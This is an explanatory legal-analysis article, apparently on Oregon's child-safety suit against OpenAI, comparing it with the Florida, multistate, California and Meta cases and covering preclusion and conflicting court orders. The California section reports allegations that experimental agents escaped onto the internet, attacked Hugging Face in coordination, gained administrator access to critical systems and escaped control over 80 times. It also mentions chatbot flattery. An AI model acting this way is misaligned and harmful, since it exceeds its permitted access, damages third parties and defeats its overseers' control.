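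One allegation from the October suits could help Oregon's case in Portland. Those states allege that the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app contributed to a false appearance of safety. A parent deciding whether to allow the app may check its rating without visiting OpenAI's parental-controls page. OpenAI could answer that a rating describes the intended audience and does not guarantee that every conversation is suitable. Still, the rating is a short, definite statement that parents can see when they decide.

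Other parts of that alleged appearance of safety would help Oregon less. The eight states cite OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Both may bear on what the company valued, but neither describes how ChatGPT responds when a child mentions suicide.

### California's different complaint

California sued OpenAI on Monday 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026), the day before Oregon did. California's case has little to do with children.

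The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental agents reached the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack allegedly lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together. California also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

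The state also describes an attack in which experimental agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's critical systems. It accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If that is true, Oregon should expect a long dispute over documents too.

California sued under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state seeks monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and abatement, an order to end a nuisance or pay for removing it. The usual maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, a tenth of Oregon's.

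Florida's suit also has a nuisance claim, but state courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it while knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. OpenAI could lose a nuisance claim in one state and defeat a similar one in another, with both courts correctly applying their own state's law.

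California and Oregon both allege that OpenAI's practices fell short of its assurances. California alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and constant monitoring, then failed to follow its own policies. Oregon alleges that the company promised parents protections that did not work. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. A judge in Portland would probably not let Oregon prove that OpenAI misled parents just by showing that it misled people about cybersecurity, but shared managers or a common approval process could make some of that evidence relevant.

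In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by OpenAI's actions on children's safety after the Raines sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI might quote him to show that it took regulators' concerns seriously. But he spoke almost a year before ChatGPT for Teens, so he was not endorsing the assurances Oregon is challenging.

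### What the states coordinate

Attorneys general from both parties have brought these suits. Republicans brought Florida's case and seven of the eight October cases, while Mayes, Bonta and Rayfield are Democrats. This makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the litigation as one party's campaign, though it isn't evidence that the allegations are true.

New York and California's joint inquiry into ChatGPT became public in June 2026. States can use such an inquiry to share documents and negotiate with a company before deciding whether to sue. Bonta's November case followed his office's separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack, announced two months earlier, according to Barmann. Coverage of Oregon's suit does not connect it to the joint inquiry.

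No single judge is in charge of the state cases. A panel of judges can send similar federal suits to one court for pretrial work, but it has no power over suits in state courts, and a Florida judge cannot take over a case in Iowa. OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court and failed. In October, Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state courts with many of the same claims, and Oregon has since added a tenth.

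The Canadian province of British Columbia also sued OpenAI in September 2026, but no ruling there would bind a judge in Portland. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law expects four private suits it filed on 14 October to join the coordinated proceeding in California.

### What a ruling in one state means in another

Each state's highest court has the final word on that state's consumer law. If Florida's Supreme Court held that OpenAI's safety page was not deceptive, an Oregon judge could find the opinion persuasive but would still have to apply Oregon's statute. A decision by a trial judge in Iowa would carry less weight. Only the US Supreme Court could settle a question for all the states, and only a question of federal law, such as how the First Amendment applies to a chatbot's replies.

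A finding of fact against OpenAI in another state could keep the company from contesting the same fact in Oregon, under a doctrine called issue preclusion. For example, if a jury in another state found that OpenAI knew in August 2026 that its alerts would not work on new accounts, Oregon could ask its court to treat that fact as settled. The fact would have to be the same in both cases and necessary to the first judgment, and OpenAI would need to have had a fair chance to contest it.

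An Oregon judge would generally give a jury's finding from another state the same effect it has in that state. Florida usually lets only the parties to the first case rely on such a finding, so a Florida verdict probably would not help Oregon in this way. Since *Bernhard v. Bank of America* (1942), California has let people who were not parties to the first case use its findings against the losing party. But California's suit is about hacking, so a finding there is unlikely to settle what OpenAI knew about alerts to parents.

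The rule favors the states over OpenAI. If OpenAI defeated Florida, the result would not bind Oregon, because Oregon would not have had a chance to present its own evidence. A series of wins would still give the company persuasive opinions to cite and might encourage other states to settle cheaply.

Evidence from one state's case can be used in another more easily than a verdict can. An internal message that OpenAI handed over in Arizona might be useful in Oregon, and a witness who changed their account between the two cases would have to explain why. A judge can restrict the sharing of confidential documents, so Oregon may have to request them itself, but it would at least know what to request.

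### How court orders could conflict

If the state lawsuits end in different orders, OpenAI could still comply with all of them unless one court forbids what another requires. For example, if one court required an alert within an hour and another within 15 minutes, the company could satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline everywhere.

For example, an Oregon judge might order OpenAI to keep teenagers' crisis conversations for two years so that a monitor could check whether the alerts worked. A Montana judge, concerned about privacy, might order the company to delete minors' conversations after 30 days. OpenAI could apply each order to accounts from that state. But a boy from Portland who spent the summer in Helena could fall under both orders, unless the judges had specified whether his home or his location counted.

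Neither judge would automatically have to defer to the other. OpenAI could ask one of them to change their order, and courts often try to avoid requiring a company to violate another court's order. The two attorneys general could also agree on common wording for both orders.

An order about training a model is harder to confine to one state than an order about a feature. OpenAI can switch off a feature for users in Florida, but it does not build a separate model for each state. If Florida won a halt to new development, teenagers in Oregon would also go without whatever OpenAI had planned to release, including improvements Oregon might want.

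The US Constitution places some limits on how far Oregon's case can reach beyond the state. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. Oregon should therefore count only violations involving people in Oregon, even if people elsewhere read the same page. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the court held that effects on farms in other states were not enough by themselves to strike down a California law. OpenAI could argue against an order because of its effects outside Oregon, but that argument would not automatically succeed.

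OpenAI may find it cheaper to adopt the strictest workable rule nationwide than to maintain eleven versions of ChatGPT. Oregon families could then benefit from another state's win even if Oregon loses its own case.

### The case against Meta as a model

In October 2023, Oregon and 32 other states jointly brought a similar lawsuit against Meta in federal court in California, while several more sued separately. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep young people using them, misled the public about the dangers, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Bernard and Hendrix write that many of the October claims against OpenAI echo that litigation.

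Meta settled in August 2026, shortly before a trial, and agreed to redesign both platforms. Press coverage that month had put the states' demands at $1.4 trillion, so the demands were a poor predictor of Oregon's share of the settlement, which was more than $125 million. A $125 million payment from OpenAI would be about 6 percent of the $2.035 billion Rayfield is seeking.

The settlement also gives OpenAI a reason to take the states' demands for product changes seriously, because attorneys general persuaded Meta to change its products as well as pay. But a judge might not have ordered all the changes Meta agreed to if the case had gone to trial. The states also negotiated with Meta as a large group, whereas Oregon has sued OpenAI on its own.

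The evidence of deception is similar in the Meta and OpenAI cases. In both, the states compare what the company told parents with what it allegedly knew. They also describe features that encourage children to keep using the products: endless feeds and notifications in Meta's case, and flattery and imitation of human emotion in OpenAI's.

Meta's and OpenAI's motives differ more than that comparison suggests. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so another hour on Instagram usually means more advertisements. A ChatGPT subscriber pays the same monthly fee however long the conversations are, and longer ones cost OpenAI more to run. Florida argues that OpenAI benefits in another way, by using people's data to improve its product and raise its market value. Oregon would need evidence of a benefit like this to show that OpenAI profited from children's dependence.

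It is also harder for OpenAI than for Meta to blame what other people wrote, because ChatGPT composes its own replies. But the states can more easily describe a change to Instagram, such as ending video autoplay, than a change that makes a chatbot respond well to every distressed child.

Researchers had studied social media and young people for more than a decade before Meta settled, and a former employee had made the company's internal research public in 2021. The evidence on teenagers and chatbots is much newer. It also goes out of date quickly, because children may be using a new model by the time an expert has tested an older one for a trial. In its complaint, Florida notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April.

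The Meta case took almost three years from complaint to settlement. If Oregon's suit against OpenAI took as long, it would end in the autumn of 2029, when a child who was 13 when it was filed would be 15 or 16.
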